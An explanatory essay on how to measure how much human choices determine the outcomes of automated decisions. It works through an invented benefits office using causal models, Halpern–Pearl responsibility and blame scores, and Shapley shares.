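# Measuring how much human choices determine the outcomes of automated decisions

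## What is being measured, and one case to test the measures on

Human causal influence is the extent to which an outcome depends on what a person chooses. It is hard to judge when software recommends, filters or carries out decisions but a person has the final say. An official may have full authority to reject a computer's recommendations and still, over a year, change almost none of the outcomes. Philosophers, computer scientists, engineers and political theorists have proposed numbers or formal tests to measure how much difference such a person makes. Their results often conflict, partly because they are not all measuring the same thing.

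From 2014, job centres in Poland used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that the designers meant the tool as advice, with the clerk making the final decision. In practice, many clerks let the computer decide. Others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment, and some adjusted it to suit the expectations of the unemployed person. Clerks with the same legal power and the same tool therefore had quite different amounts of influence, and an outsider could not tell from the rules which clerks had more. In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44% of staff called the tool useless for their everyday work. The government dropped it in 2019, after the Constitutional Court had ruled against the law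 behind it.

A human signature also reassures people, sometimes wrongly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that organisations running automated decision systems, and the people subject to them, may assume that a system with human oversight will always perform reliably. A measure of how much human choices determine outcomes would also help people track gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) counts this among the ways people can lose control.

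### The benefits office

The running case is an invented benefits office that receives 1,000 applications a month. A model scores each application and recommends refusal for 300 and approval for 700. A caseworker makes the final decision. She overrides 5% of the recommendations in each group, approving 15 applications that the model marked for refusal and refusing 35 that it marked for approval. The total is 300 − 15 + 35 = 320 refusals a month. Her manager sets the model's threshold, the score at which a recommendation changes from approval to refusal.

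Her override rate, the share of recommendations from which she departs, is 5%. That is compatible with careful work and with careless work.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Whether the caseworker is responsible for the 320 refusals depends on what "responsible" means. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a post, which for the caseworker include deciding claims. Legal liability is exposure to legal sanction. Moral responsibility means being the author of an outcome, or being open to blame for it. Causal responsibility means being a cause of an outcome, and it is the only sense the measures cover.

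Causal, moral and legal responsibility do not always coincide. *What's my role?* (2024) treats a causal contribution as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility; blame ordinarily also requires some knowledge and control. The law can hold someone vicariously responsible for an outcome they did not causally contribute to, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake.

Automation widens the gap between the responsibility that comes with a person's role and her causal effect on outcomes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, give three reasons. An operator may have duties without the authority to carry them out. She may have the authority but face a system too opaque to supervise. Or she may have the authority and be able to supervise the system, but barely change the probabilities of the outcomes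 because they depend mostly on chance in the machine or the environment. In each situation the law may treat her as fully responsible. Douer and Meyer borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when the system fails. They also treat some causal responsibility as necessary for meaningful human control, the standard that many policies now invoke.

Porter and colleagues count a party as causally responsible if it was a cause of the outcome, however minor. The model, the caseworker and the manager would all normally qualify. This definition suits an accident inquiry, where the aim is to find everyone involved, but distinguishing a diligent clerk from an idle one requires a definition that allows for degrees of responsibility.

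*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Even a perfect measure of how much influence people have would cover only the first of these.

### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents often describe the person's position as *in the loop* or *on the loop*, and people use both phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines them causally. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. She is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and she can step in to stop or change them. For example, a machine that acts only once someone approves has a human in the loop, while a machine that acts unless someone vetoes the decision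 within a limited time has a human on the loop.

The caseworker is in the loop because no letter goes out until she signs it. If the office let each recommendation take effect after two days unless she objected, she would be on the loop, though her daily work might not change. The manager is on the loop in a different way. He sets a threshold in advance and revises it in light of results, which influences the decisions as a whole without his intervening in individual cases.

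Baum and Laux explicitly count a mandatory sign-off as in the loop, however routine it has become. The phrase therefore establishes that the signature is necessary, but not whether any judgement lies behind it. They also discuss a watchful supervisor on the loop who sees nothing wrong and does nothing. She makes no causal difference to that decision, but she would have stopped it if it had been defective. A measure based only on what happened will not capture her role.

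### Computing what would have happened

Questions about influence are questions about what would happen if something were different, and most of the measures answer them with a *structural causal model*: a set of variables, with an equation for each saying how other variables fix its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
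- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the yes-or-no variables are 1 or 0. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. Suppose someone uses kerosene and a match to hold the flame at low, whatever the gas level. To work out the result, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and solve the model again. The meat is now rare, but the gas level is still 3, because an intervention can change a variable's effects but not its causes. This intervention is written do(Flame = 1). In the general definition, from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a model consists of outside variables with a probability distribution over them,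 inside variables, and a function for each inside variable, and do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x.

Setting a variable can give a very different answer from observing it. The Encyclopedia gives the example of a woman whose occasional potassium deficiency makes her both eat bananas and suffer migraines. On days when she eats a banana, the chance of a migraine is about 0.65, and on other days it is about 0.12. But if someone else decides whether she eats one, regardless of her potassium level, the chance is 0.26 either way, because bananas have no effect on her migraines.

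Three equations describe the benefits office. Let *M* be the model's recommendation, *C* the caseworker's decision and *R* the result, each 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. Let *S* be 1 when the caseworker departs from the recommendation, which happens with probability 0.05, and 0 otherwise.

- *M* = whatever the model computes from the file
- *C* = *M* if *S* = 0, and the opposite of *M* if *S* = 1
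- *R* = *C*

The *interventional effect* of a variable is the change in the probability of the outcome when one sets the variable to one value rather than another. For the caseworker's decision on an application drawn at random it is

Pr(*R* = 1 | do(*C* = 1)) − Pr(*R* = 1 | do(*C* = 0)) = 1 − 0 = 1.00.

For the model's recommendation it is

Pr(*R* = 1 | do(*M* = 1)) − Pr(*R* = 1 | do(*M* = 0)) = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

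The two figures can add up to 1.90 because they are not shares of a total. The recommendation affects the result through the decision. It changes the decision by 0.90, and the decision changes the result by 1.00. A figure of 1.00 for the human therefore does not mean that the machine had no effect.

The 0.90 also rests on the assumption that the caseworker's departures from the recommendation do not depend on what is in the file. She might instead never look at the recommendation and reach her own verdict from each file, matching the model 95% of the time because both respond to the same facts. The monthly log would be identical, but setting the recommendation by fiat would change nothing, so its interventional effect would be zero. The file would be a common cause of the recommendation and her decision, like the potassium deficiency in the earlier example.

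A *counterfactual* asks how a particular case would have gone if something had been different, given what we know actually happened. Suppose the caseworker pressed the wrong button for one of the 35 applicants who were refused although the model had marked them for approval. Would she have been refused if the model had recommended refusal? For a new application, that recommendation leads to refusal with probability 0.95. For this applicant, we infer from the record that a slip occurred (*S* = 1), keep that value, change the recommendation to refusal (*M* = 1) and solve the equations again. The caseworker still presses the wrong button, so the applicant gets her money. Both calculations use the same equations, but the counterfactual also uses the evidence of what happened in her case.

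### Four variants of the office

The reasons behind the caseworker's behaviour matter more than her override rate, so the office comes in four variants.

In the **slip variant**, her departures are random errors, so the assumption behind the 0.90 holds by construction. In the **rubber-stamp variant**, she signs every file without reading it, so refusals equal the model's 300. In the **agreeing variant**, she checks every file and would correct any error, but the model makes none this month, so refusals are again 300. In the **capped variant**, she makes random errors, as in the slip variant, but a budget fixes refusals at 320, so if she changes the decision on one file, the office must change another the opposite way.

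| Variant | Departures | Refusals | Effect of her decision | Effect of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 50 | 320 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Rubber-stamp | 0 | 300 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreeing | 0 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Capped | 50 | 320, always | 1.00 on the applicant, 0 on the total | 0.90 on the applicant, 0 on the total |

The caseworker's figure is 1.00 even when she signs everything unread, because an intervention on her decision overrides whatever normally produces it, including her habit of never disagreeing. The figure therefore measures how much her signature can change the outcome, but not how she uses that power. The recommendation's effect does distinguish the rubber-stamp variant (1.00) from the agreeing variant (0.00), although the two leave identical records. But calculating that effect requires knowing what the caseworker would do when the model is wrong, and the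 model made no errors this month.

### Four choices behind any measure

Measuring influence requires answering four questions, and much of the apparent disagreement between measures comes from answering them differently.

One question is whose choice counts. It is usually the caseworker's, but the manager could alter more outcomes by changing the threshold once than the caseworker did with her 50 departures. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that research on oversight focuses on the professional and neglects the person subject to the decision, who may have no opportunity to question or reshape it. An applicant's influence could therefore score near zero even in an office where every official's influence scores high.

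The caseworker's influence also depends on *which outcome* is measured. In the capped variant, she determines whether a given applicant gets the money but has no effect on how many applicants do. A single figure for her influence would have to leave out one of these facts.

The measure also needs an *alternative* for comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes a case in which Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. The theft made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but made no difference compared with paying for the same cake. At the benefits office, comparing a refusal with an approval gives the caseworker a score of 1.00. Comparing her presence with an arrangement in which the recommendations take effect unsigned gives a much lower score, because 50 outcomes in 1,000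 change in the slip variant and none change in the rubber-stamp or agreeing variants. The zero seems unfair to her in the agreeing variant, where she checked every file.

The last choice is whether to measure *one event or an average*. In the slip variant, the caseworker approved 15 applicants against the recommendation, and her slip decided the outcome for each of them. Averaged over the month, slips changed one outcome in twenty. Douer and Meyer argue that system designers need the average over future cases, which they call prospective responsibility. A refused applicant who wants to know why she has no money this month is asking about one event.

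## Degree of responsibility for a single outcome

The refused applicant is asking about an *actual cause*, an event that brought about the outcome in a particular case. "His smoking gave him cancer" names an actual cause, while "smoking causes cancer" states a general tendency. Lawyers usually start with the "but for" test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works in an office with one caseworker, because the applicant would have received the money if the caseworker had approved the application.

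The but-for test fails when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe a siege in London at which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at them. The post-mortem found wounds to his brain, heart and liver, any one of which would have killed him. He would still have died if any single shot had not been fired, so by the but-for test no marksman killed him. Each shot would pass the test if the death were described more finely, since he would not have died in exactly that way from two wounds, but the exact pattern of wounds hardly matters to an inquest into what killed him.

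### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for idea but let the test run in altered circumstances. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a version with three conditions. Within a given structural causal model, the event *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- AC1: the event and the outcome both happened.
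- AC2: one can divide the model's inside variables into a set *Z*, which includes *X*, and a set *W*, and find other values *x′* for *X* and *w′* for *W*, such that (a) the outcome does not occur when *X* = *x′* and *W* = *w′*, and (b) the outcome does occur when *X* = *x* and *W* = *w′*, even if one resets any of the other variables in *Z* to the values they actually had.
- AC3: no smaller part of *X* = *x* meets AC2. This stops "she threw the rock and sneezed" from counting as a cause.

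*W* is the set of variables that describe the altered circumstances, and *w′* may keep some of them at their actual values. For the first marksman, let *W* be the other two shots and suppose that neither of those marksmen fires. The barrister then lives if the first marksman also holds fire, which satisfies (a), and dies if he fires, which satisfies (b). His shot is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so are the other two.

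Condition (b) matters when one cause acts before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Under (a) alone, Billy's throw would count as a cause, because if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would have broken only if Billy threw. To distinguish the two throws, the modeller adds a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle, which Billy's did not. Condition (b) requires the bottle to break when Billy throws, Suzy does not, and his rock still does not hit it. The bottle stays whole in that case, so Billy's throw is not a cause.

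*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) makes the definition stricter and simpler. The tester may freeze the variables in *W* at their actual values but may not change them, so condition (b) holds automatically. Suzy's throw counts as a cause because the bottle survives if her throw is removed while the fact that Billy's rock did not hit is held fixed. In the marksmen example, freezing variables does not make any single shot a cause. The three shots together form the cause, and each is only *part* of a cause.

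The change removes some strange results. Suppose a candidate wins 17–2 and a third candidate gets no votes. The earlier versions count the two people who voted against the winner as causes of his victory, because if eight of his supporters had switched to the third candidate, either of those two people could have forced a tie by switching too. The 2015 version does not count them as causes.

### From a verdict to a number

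Chockler and Halpern turned the number of changes into a score. An event's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

1 / (*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of variables in *W* whose values must change before the outcome hinges on the event. An event that is not a cause scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner takes all 11 votes, five other people must switch before any one supporter's vote becomes decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's supporters is already decisive and scores 1. The five who voted for the loser score 0. At the siege, each marksman scores 1/3. The barrister's act of aiming the gun scores 1 because, in Lagnado and colleagues' model of the case, the police would not have fired otherwise.

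For the 2015 definition, the formula is 1/*k*, where *k* counts the variables in the joint cause plus any others the tester has to freeze. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses this formula to determine who is responsible when a team's plan fails. Each voter in the 11–0 vote again gets 1/6, because it takes six votes to form a cause. But the two formulas can give different scores. Suzy gets 1 under the first and 1/2 under the second, because only the second counts frozen variables.

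Chockler and Halpern also suggest using the score to test fault tolerance. A component that scores 1 is a single point of failure, so an engineer wants every score to be low. But for human choices to matter, the humans' scores should be high, and the two aims conflict as soon as an office adds a second approver.

### One refusal at the benefits office

In the slip variant, the caseworker followed the model on 285 of its 300 recommendations to refuse. In each of those 285 cases, the applicant would have been successful if the caseworker had approved the application, so her decision scores 1. The model's recommendation also scores 1, because she would have approved the application if the model had recommended approval. Like the interventional effects, these scores are not shares of a fixed total. Dividing such a total among the contributors requires a different method, such as Shapley shares.

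In the rubber-stamp and agreeing variants, the scores match the interventional effects. The model scores 1 in the rubber-stamp variant and 0 in the agreeing variant. She scores 1 in both, so her score again does not depend on whether she reads the files.

A high score also does not mean that a contributor favoured the outcome. For the 35 applicants whom she refused by mistake, the model's recommendation to *approve* scores 1 for the refusal, because the same mistake would have turned a recommendation to refuse into an approval.

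A second version of the example adds another approver, and either officer's signature alone is enough to refuse. Both officers follow the model's recommendation to refuse and sign. Each officer's signature would change the outcome only if the other had not signed, so *k* = 1 and each officer scores 1/2. The model still scores 1, because a different recommendation would have changed both signatures. If the second officer instead judges the file independently and also decides to refuse, the model's score drops to 1/2 as well.

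| Who can refuse | First officer | Second officer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, who follows the model | 1 | – | 1 |
| Either officer; both follow the model | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either officer; the second judges independently | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only both together; both follow the model | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding a human who defers to the machine therefore lowers the humans' scores without changing the machine's. Under the rule in the last row, both officers score 1 again for refusals, but if both approve an application, each scores only 1/2 for the approval.

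### What the agent knew and intended

The degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. For an agent who was unsure of them, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is her expected degree of responsibility. This is the average of her degrees of responsibility in the situations she thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability she gave each situation. Suppose that one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The man who fires it has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

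Suppose that in the office where either signature is enough, the first officer believed there was a 95% chance that her colleague would also refuse. Her degree of blame is then 0.95 × 1/2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.525.

The choice of which beliefs to use in calculating blame can matter more than the formula. Suppose that, according to the model's manual, one in five of the self-employed applicants it marks for refusal is eligible, but the only caseworker has not read the manual and believes the model is never wrong. Her degree of blame for refusing an eligible applicant is 0 under her actual beliefs and 0.2 under the beliefs she should have had. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories use one or the other, or the beliefs someone holds after the event.

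Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what the agent did with what else she could have done. For an action *a* and an alternative *a′*, let δ be the amount by which *a* made the outcome more likely than *a′* would have, or zero if it did not. The *degree of blameworthiness* relative to *a′* is

δ × (*N* − max(cost of *a′* − cost of *a*, 0)) / *N*,

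and the overall degree is the highest value across all the alternatives. *N* is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger *N* gives cost less weight as an excuse. Suppose that signing a self-employed applicant's refusal unread gives a 0.20 chance of a wrong decision, and that reading the file cuts it to 0.05 but takes 20 minutes. With *N* set at 60 minutes, the caseworker's blameworthiness for a wrong decision is 0.15 × 40/60 = 0.10. Approving the application unread would be wrong even more often, so that alternative does not raise the figure.

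Intention is tested separately. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she would have acted differently had her action not affected it. A caseworker who signs refusals to clear her queue would sign them even if her signature had no effect on whether applicants were refused, so she does not intend the refusals. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to combine intention with blameworthiness.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure can assign almost no blame to each member of a group for an outcome they caused together. If many fishermen each expect the others to overfish, each can reason that his own restraint would change almost nothing, so all come out nearly blameless for the collapse of the stock. Similarly, each of the two officers thinks the other 95% likely to refuse, so each raised the chance of refusal only from 0.95 to 1, and her blameworthiness is at most 0.05. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner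 suggest treating the group as a single agent, whose blameworthiness would be close to 1, and using the Chockler–Halpern scores to help divide it among the members, but they say this needs more work.

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) instead holds an agent responsible for an outcome if she had control over her action, the action caused the outcome, and she believed she could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. He considers an AI system to have control over any action that results from its program running correctly. The belief condition still requires something that serves as the system's beliefs about outcomes, which a simple scoring model may not have.

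The dispute is over what the agent should have tried to minimise. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees hold that she should have minimised the probability of *causing* the outcome. Beckers objects with an example in which two assassins each have a switch, and a bomb explodes if either switch is on. The second assassin thinks it 60% likely that the first will turn on his switch, so by turning on his own he raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But the off position of his switch helps to arm one of the detonators, so he would have a 60% chance of being a cause of the explosion if he left it off and a 40% chance if he turned it on. Turning it on is therefore the right choice by Braham and van Hees's condition, but Beckers thinks it makes him plainly responsible.

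Minimising the probability of the outcome, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure suggests, gives the right answer there but fails for a firing squad whose members are each certain that the others will shoot. No member makes the death more likely, so by this measure none of them is responsible. Beckers therefore proposes that an agent should first make the outcome as unlikely as possible and then, among equally good options, make it as unlikely as possible that she causes it. He defines the degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of causing it, where α expresses how much causing the outcome matters in itself. For each of our two officers, the degree is 0.05 + α. Beckers does not fix α, although nearly the whole score depends on it here.

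He also rejects the 2015 definition of a cause, partly because of a case in Rosenberg and Glymour's *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality* (2018). A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once, though one shot would have been enough. Under the 2015 definition, only the leader is a cause, because changing his choice alone would have changed everyone's. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable".

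The same thing can happen at the benefits office if a refusal mark from either the model or the caseworker is enough, and the caseworker always copies the model's mark. Under the 2015 definition, she scores 0 because her habit of deferring means she is not even part of a cause. Under the 2004 definition, she scores 1/2. Beckers prefers a definition that counts her as a cause. Under that definition, her choice must belong to a set of events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it, and the opposite choice must not have been able to produce the outcome by the same route.

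### How well the scores match people's judgments

Lagnado and colleagues review experiments in which people rated how responsible each member of a team was for its win or loss. In one, teams of four estimated the number of triangles in a figure. People rated a player less responsible when more changes were needed to make that player decisive, and the Chockler–Halpern score predicted the ratings better than the but-for test. A second experiment counts against the simpler explanation that people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. With the number of failures held constant, people blamed a player less when the teammate who succeeded could have replaced him than when the team needed both of them to succeed.

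Their own experiment, with 40 people recruited online, added *criticality*, which is how important a player seemed before anyone acted. A player whose success the team needs has a criticality of 1, and players who can replace one another divide that 1 between them. In two situations where the Chockler–Halpern score was 1/2, the average rating was 25 for a less critical player and 66 for a more critical one. Across all the situations, the score alone correlated at 0.77 with the ratings, and the score combined with criticality correlated at 0.90.

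That is weaker support for the exact formula than it looks. A yes-or-no but-for score combined with criticality reached 0.89, because the two scores made almost the same predictions in the situations tested. The stronger evidence for a graded score comes from particular comparisons. With criticality held constant, the average rating rose from 48 to 58 when the number of changes needed fell from two to one, and then to 82 when the player became decisive. The players were equals in games with clear rules, and Lagnado and colleagues leave open whether the pattern holds for managers and their staff.

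It may not hold between people and machines either. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), when a human and an AI both intended a harmful outcome, participants judged the human to be more of a cause, even when the human was further from the outcome in the causal chain. They also saw a human as a substantial cause if the human seemed to have even minimal control over the system. The caseworker and the model both score 1 for an ordinary refusal, but the public would probably not hold them equally responsible.

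### The cost of computing the scores

With three variables and one caseworker, the smallest set of changes can be found by hand, but with many variables, finding it can mean searching an enormous number of combinations. Complexity theorists classify such problems by how the work grows with the size of the model. If a problem can be solved in *polynomial time*, the work grows manageably. A problem is *NP-complete* if a proposed solution can be checked quickly but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems are thought to be harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can require solving an NP-type problem.

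| Task | Any model without feedback loops | Simpler models |
|---|---|---|
| Is one event a cause? (2004 definition) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete if all variables are yes-or-no |
| Is one event a cause by itself? (2015 definition) | NP-complete | Polynomial time if monotone |
| Degree of responsibility (2015 definition) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete if monotone, polynomial time if conjunctive |

In a *monotone* model no equation contains a "not", so a refusal at one stage can only push later stages towards refusal. In a *conjunctive* model every equation joins its inputs with "and", as when a plan succeeds only if every task is done. Alechina and colleagues proved the results for these models and showed that many team plans fit them. The slip variant does not fit them, because a slip reverses the recommendation.

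Chockler and Halpern show that an algorithm can find the degree of responsibility under the 2004 definition by calling a solver for Σ₂ᵖ problems a number of times that grows only logarithmically with the model's size. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness is much faster to compute, taking polynomial time in the number of situations and actions considered, because it compares probabilities without searching for a cause. Researchers have also built responsibility into tools that check the strategies of several interacting agents. The logic in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) is no harder to check in the worst case than an existing logic that leaves responsibility out.

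### The choice of variables

A more serious objection is that the score depends on how the modeller describes the case. In the office where either signature is enough and both officers signed, each officer scored 1/2. Suppose the software has a field for "refused on the second signature only", and the modeller includes it as a variable. An application is then refused if the first officer signed or if this field is 1, and every combination of signatures gives the same result as before. But the field was 0 in this case, which puts the second officer in Billy's position. Her score falls from 1/2 to 0, although nobody behaved differently. The first officer scores 1 under the 2004 definition and 1/2 under the 2015 one.

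Halpern does the same with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match would have started. Adding a variable for "match alone" makes the lightning the only cause. He regards this as a strength, because the variables in a model show what the modeller cares about. Halpern and Pearl had already conceded in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice of variables is subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose. Halpern's *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) calls that choice a powerful tool that people can abuse. The flexibility does little harm in an academic example, but in a dispute over a refused benefit, the office that designs the log also chooses most of the variables.

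One reply is to restrict which altered circumstances count. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) argued that equations alone are not enough to determine what caused what, and added a ranking of situations by how normal they are. Under a later version, an altered situation can be used to show that something is a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a coffee that nobody has poisoned. The drinker would have died only if someone had poisoned the coffee and the bodyguard had done nothing. That situation is not as normal as the real one, so the bodyguard's act does not count as a cause of the drinker's survival.

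The careful caseworker in the agreeing variant is in the bodyguard's position, because she checks every file but the model makes no errors. Without a normality ranking, her checking scores 1/2 for each correct decision, since it would matter if the model had erred. With a ranking, her score depends on how normal it would be for an error to go unchecked. If errors are rare and checking is the rule, that situation is less normal than what happened, and her score falls to 0. She would keep her credit only if errors and unread files were both ordinary in her office. This is a bad result for anyone trying to measure oversight, because careful staff seem to matter less in better offices.

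Under an account that includes normality, two people can also accept the same equations and still disagree about the cause, because they rank situations differently. Halpern and Hitchcock count this as an advantage in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). It may well describe how people argue, but it also means that two auditors with identical logs can reach different scores. Rosenberg and Glymour object that the normality conditions undermine the basic theory's handling of some of Halpern's own cases, while the theory without them gives implausible results. In *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), Halpern and Hitchcock accept that modellers have to justify the model they choose. An auditor who reports that a caseworker scored 1/2 would need to publish the variables and any ranking used, because readers could not interpret the score without them.

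## Dividing influence among several humans and machines

For an ordinary refusal, the model and the caseworker each have a degree of responsibility of 1, which makes 2 in total. These values are suitable for judging whether either of them could have prevented the refusal, but some decisions require shares of a fixed total. A court that orders two wrongdoers to compensate an applicant must split one sum between them, and an office that wants fewer errors must divide one budget between software and staff.

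The standard method of dividing influence is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) reports that Ferey and Dehez applied it to lawsuits in which the harm one wrongdoer does depends on what earlier wrongdoers did. The results fitted some existing case law.

### The Shapley value step by step

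The calculation starts from a function *v* that gives every possible group of parties a number. For a refusal, let *v*(*S*) be 1 if the office refuses the application when the members of *S* push for refusal and everyone else pushes for approval, and 0 if it does not. Then:

1. List every order in which the parties could join the group one at a time.
2. In each order, note how much *v* rises when a given party joins.
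3. Average that party's rises over all the orders.

For *n* parties, the share of party *j* is

Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* plus *j*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves *j* out. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* join before *j*.

Suppose a wrongful refusal requires both the model's mark and the caseworker's signature, and the caseworker decides independently of the mark. Whichever party joins first leaves *v* at 0, and the second raises it to 1. Each party is therefore credited with 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to a share of 1/2.

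Now suppose that either the mark or the signature would be enough, and both occur. Whichever party joins first raises *v* to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each again gets 1/2.

The degree of responsibility does differ between these cases, as the first two rows of the table show. The other rows cover cases with a second officer added.

| What a refusal needs | Shapley share: model | Shapley share: each officer | Degree of responsibility: model | Degree of responsibility: each officer |
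|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and signature | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Mark or signature (both occur) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mark and either of two signatures (both officers sign) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mark and both signatures | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

If a refusal requires both the machine's mark and the caseworker's signature, the caseworker could have prevented the refusal on her own, but if either is enough, she could not. Anyone checking whether human oversight could have worked needs to know which rule applied. The shares of influence do not show this, because two parties in matching positions must get half each under both rules.

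Adding a second officer whose signature is also sufficient cuts the humans' combined share from 1/2 to 1/3. Requiring both signatures instead raises it to 2/3. An office could raise the share to 10/11 by requiring ten signatures, even if nobody read the files, so the share does not measure the strength of human control.

### Sharing out the blame of a group

When a group of fishermen overfishes, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns almost no blame to each of them. Friedenberg and Halpern address this by first assigning a degree of blameworthiness to the group and then dividing it among its members.

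The fishermen's blame as a group depends on how much coordinating would have reduced the chance that the stock would collapse, discounted for how difficult coordinating would have been. If no two of them speak the same language, coordination is so difficult that even the group bears little blame. The group bears a lot of blame if its members could easily have agreed on fines.

Friedenberg and Halpern set three requirements for dividing a group's blame among its members. The individual shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming people must not change their shares. And if someone contributes at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one scenario as in another, her share in the first scenario must be at least as large as in the second. Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements.

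In the previous section's example, either of two officers can refuse an application alone. The first officer signs the refusal, believing it 95% likely that her colleague will sign too. We assume that talking to each other takes no effort. By her own beliefs, changing only her decision would have cut the chance of refusal by 0.05, changing only her colleague's by 0, and changing both by 1. Her share is therefore (0.05 + 1)/2 = 0.525, and her colleague's is (0 + 0.95)/2 = 0.475. On the individual measure she scored at most 0.05. Her share happens to equal her degree of blame under Chockler and Halpern's definition, but here the two officers' figures also add up to the group's total.

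The shares depend on what people believed. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees should pass, but five members vote no. One of the five thought each of her colleagues was 60% likely to vote yes. She also thought that *n* members campaigning together could raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5*n* percentage points at a cost of 100*n*, and that switching her own vote would cost her a further 2,000. Given those beliefs, the group's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If switching had cost only 500, hers would be 0.120 and the group's would stay the same. If she had thought campaigning less effective, at 3*n* points, the group's would fall to 0.317 but hers would rise to 0.079, because her vote would have mattered more.

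These shares add up to the group's total only if they are all based on the same beliefs and costs. If each committee member's share is based on her own beliefs, the seven shares may not add up to anything meaningful, so someone has to choose whose beliefs to use.

Some philosophers doubt that blame can always be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's fault can be like the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine, not from a fixed amount supplied by each. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that shares add up. The simplest case at the benefits office gives his view some support. When a refusal needs both the mark and the signature, neither has any effect alone, and the figure of 1/2 comes from treating the parties alike, not from finding out who contributed more.

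### Decisions that follow one another

So far each party has acted once, but in a hospital or a benefits office, people and machines act repeatedly, and an early action changes what the others see and do later. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies this with a model in which several agents act over a series of steps, each seeing only part of the situation.

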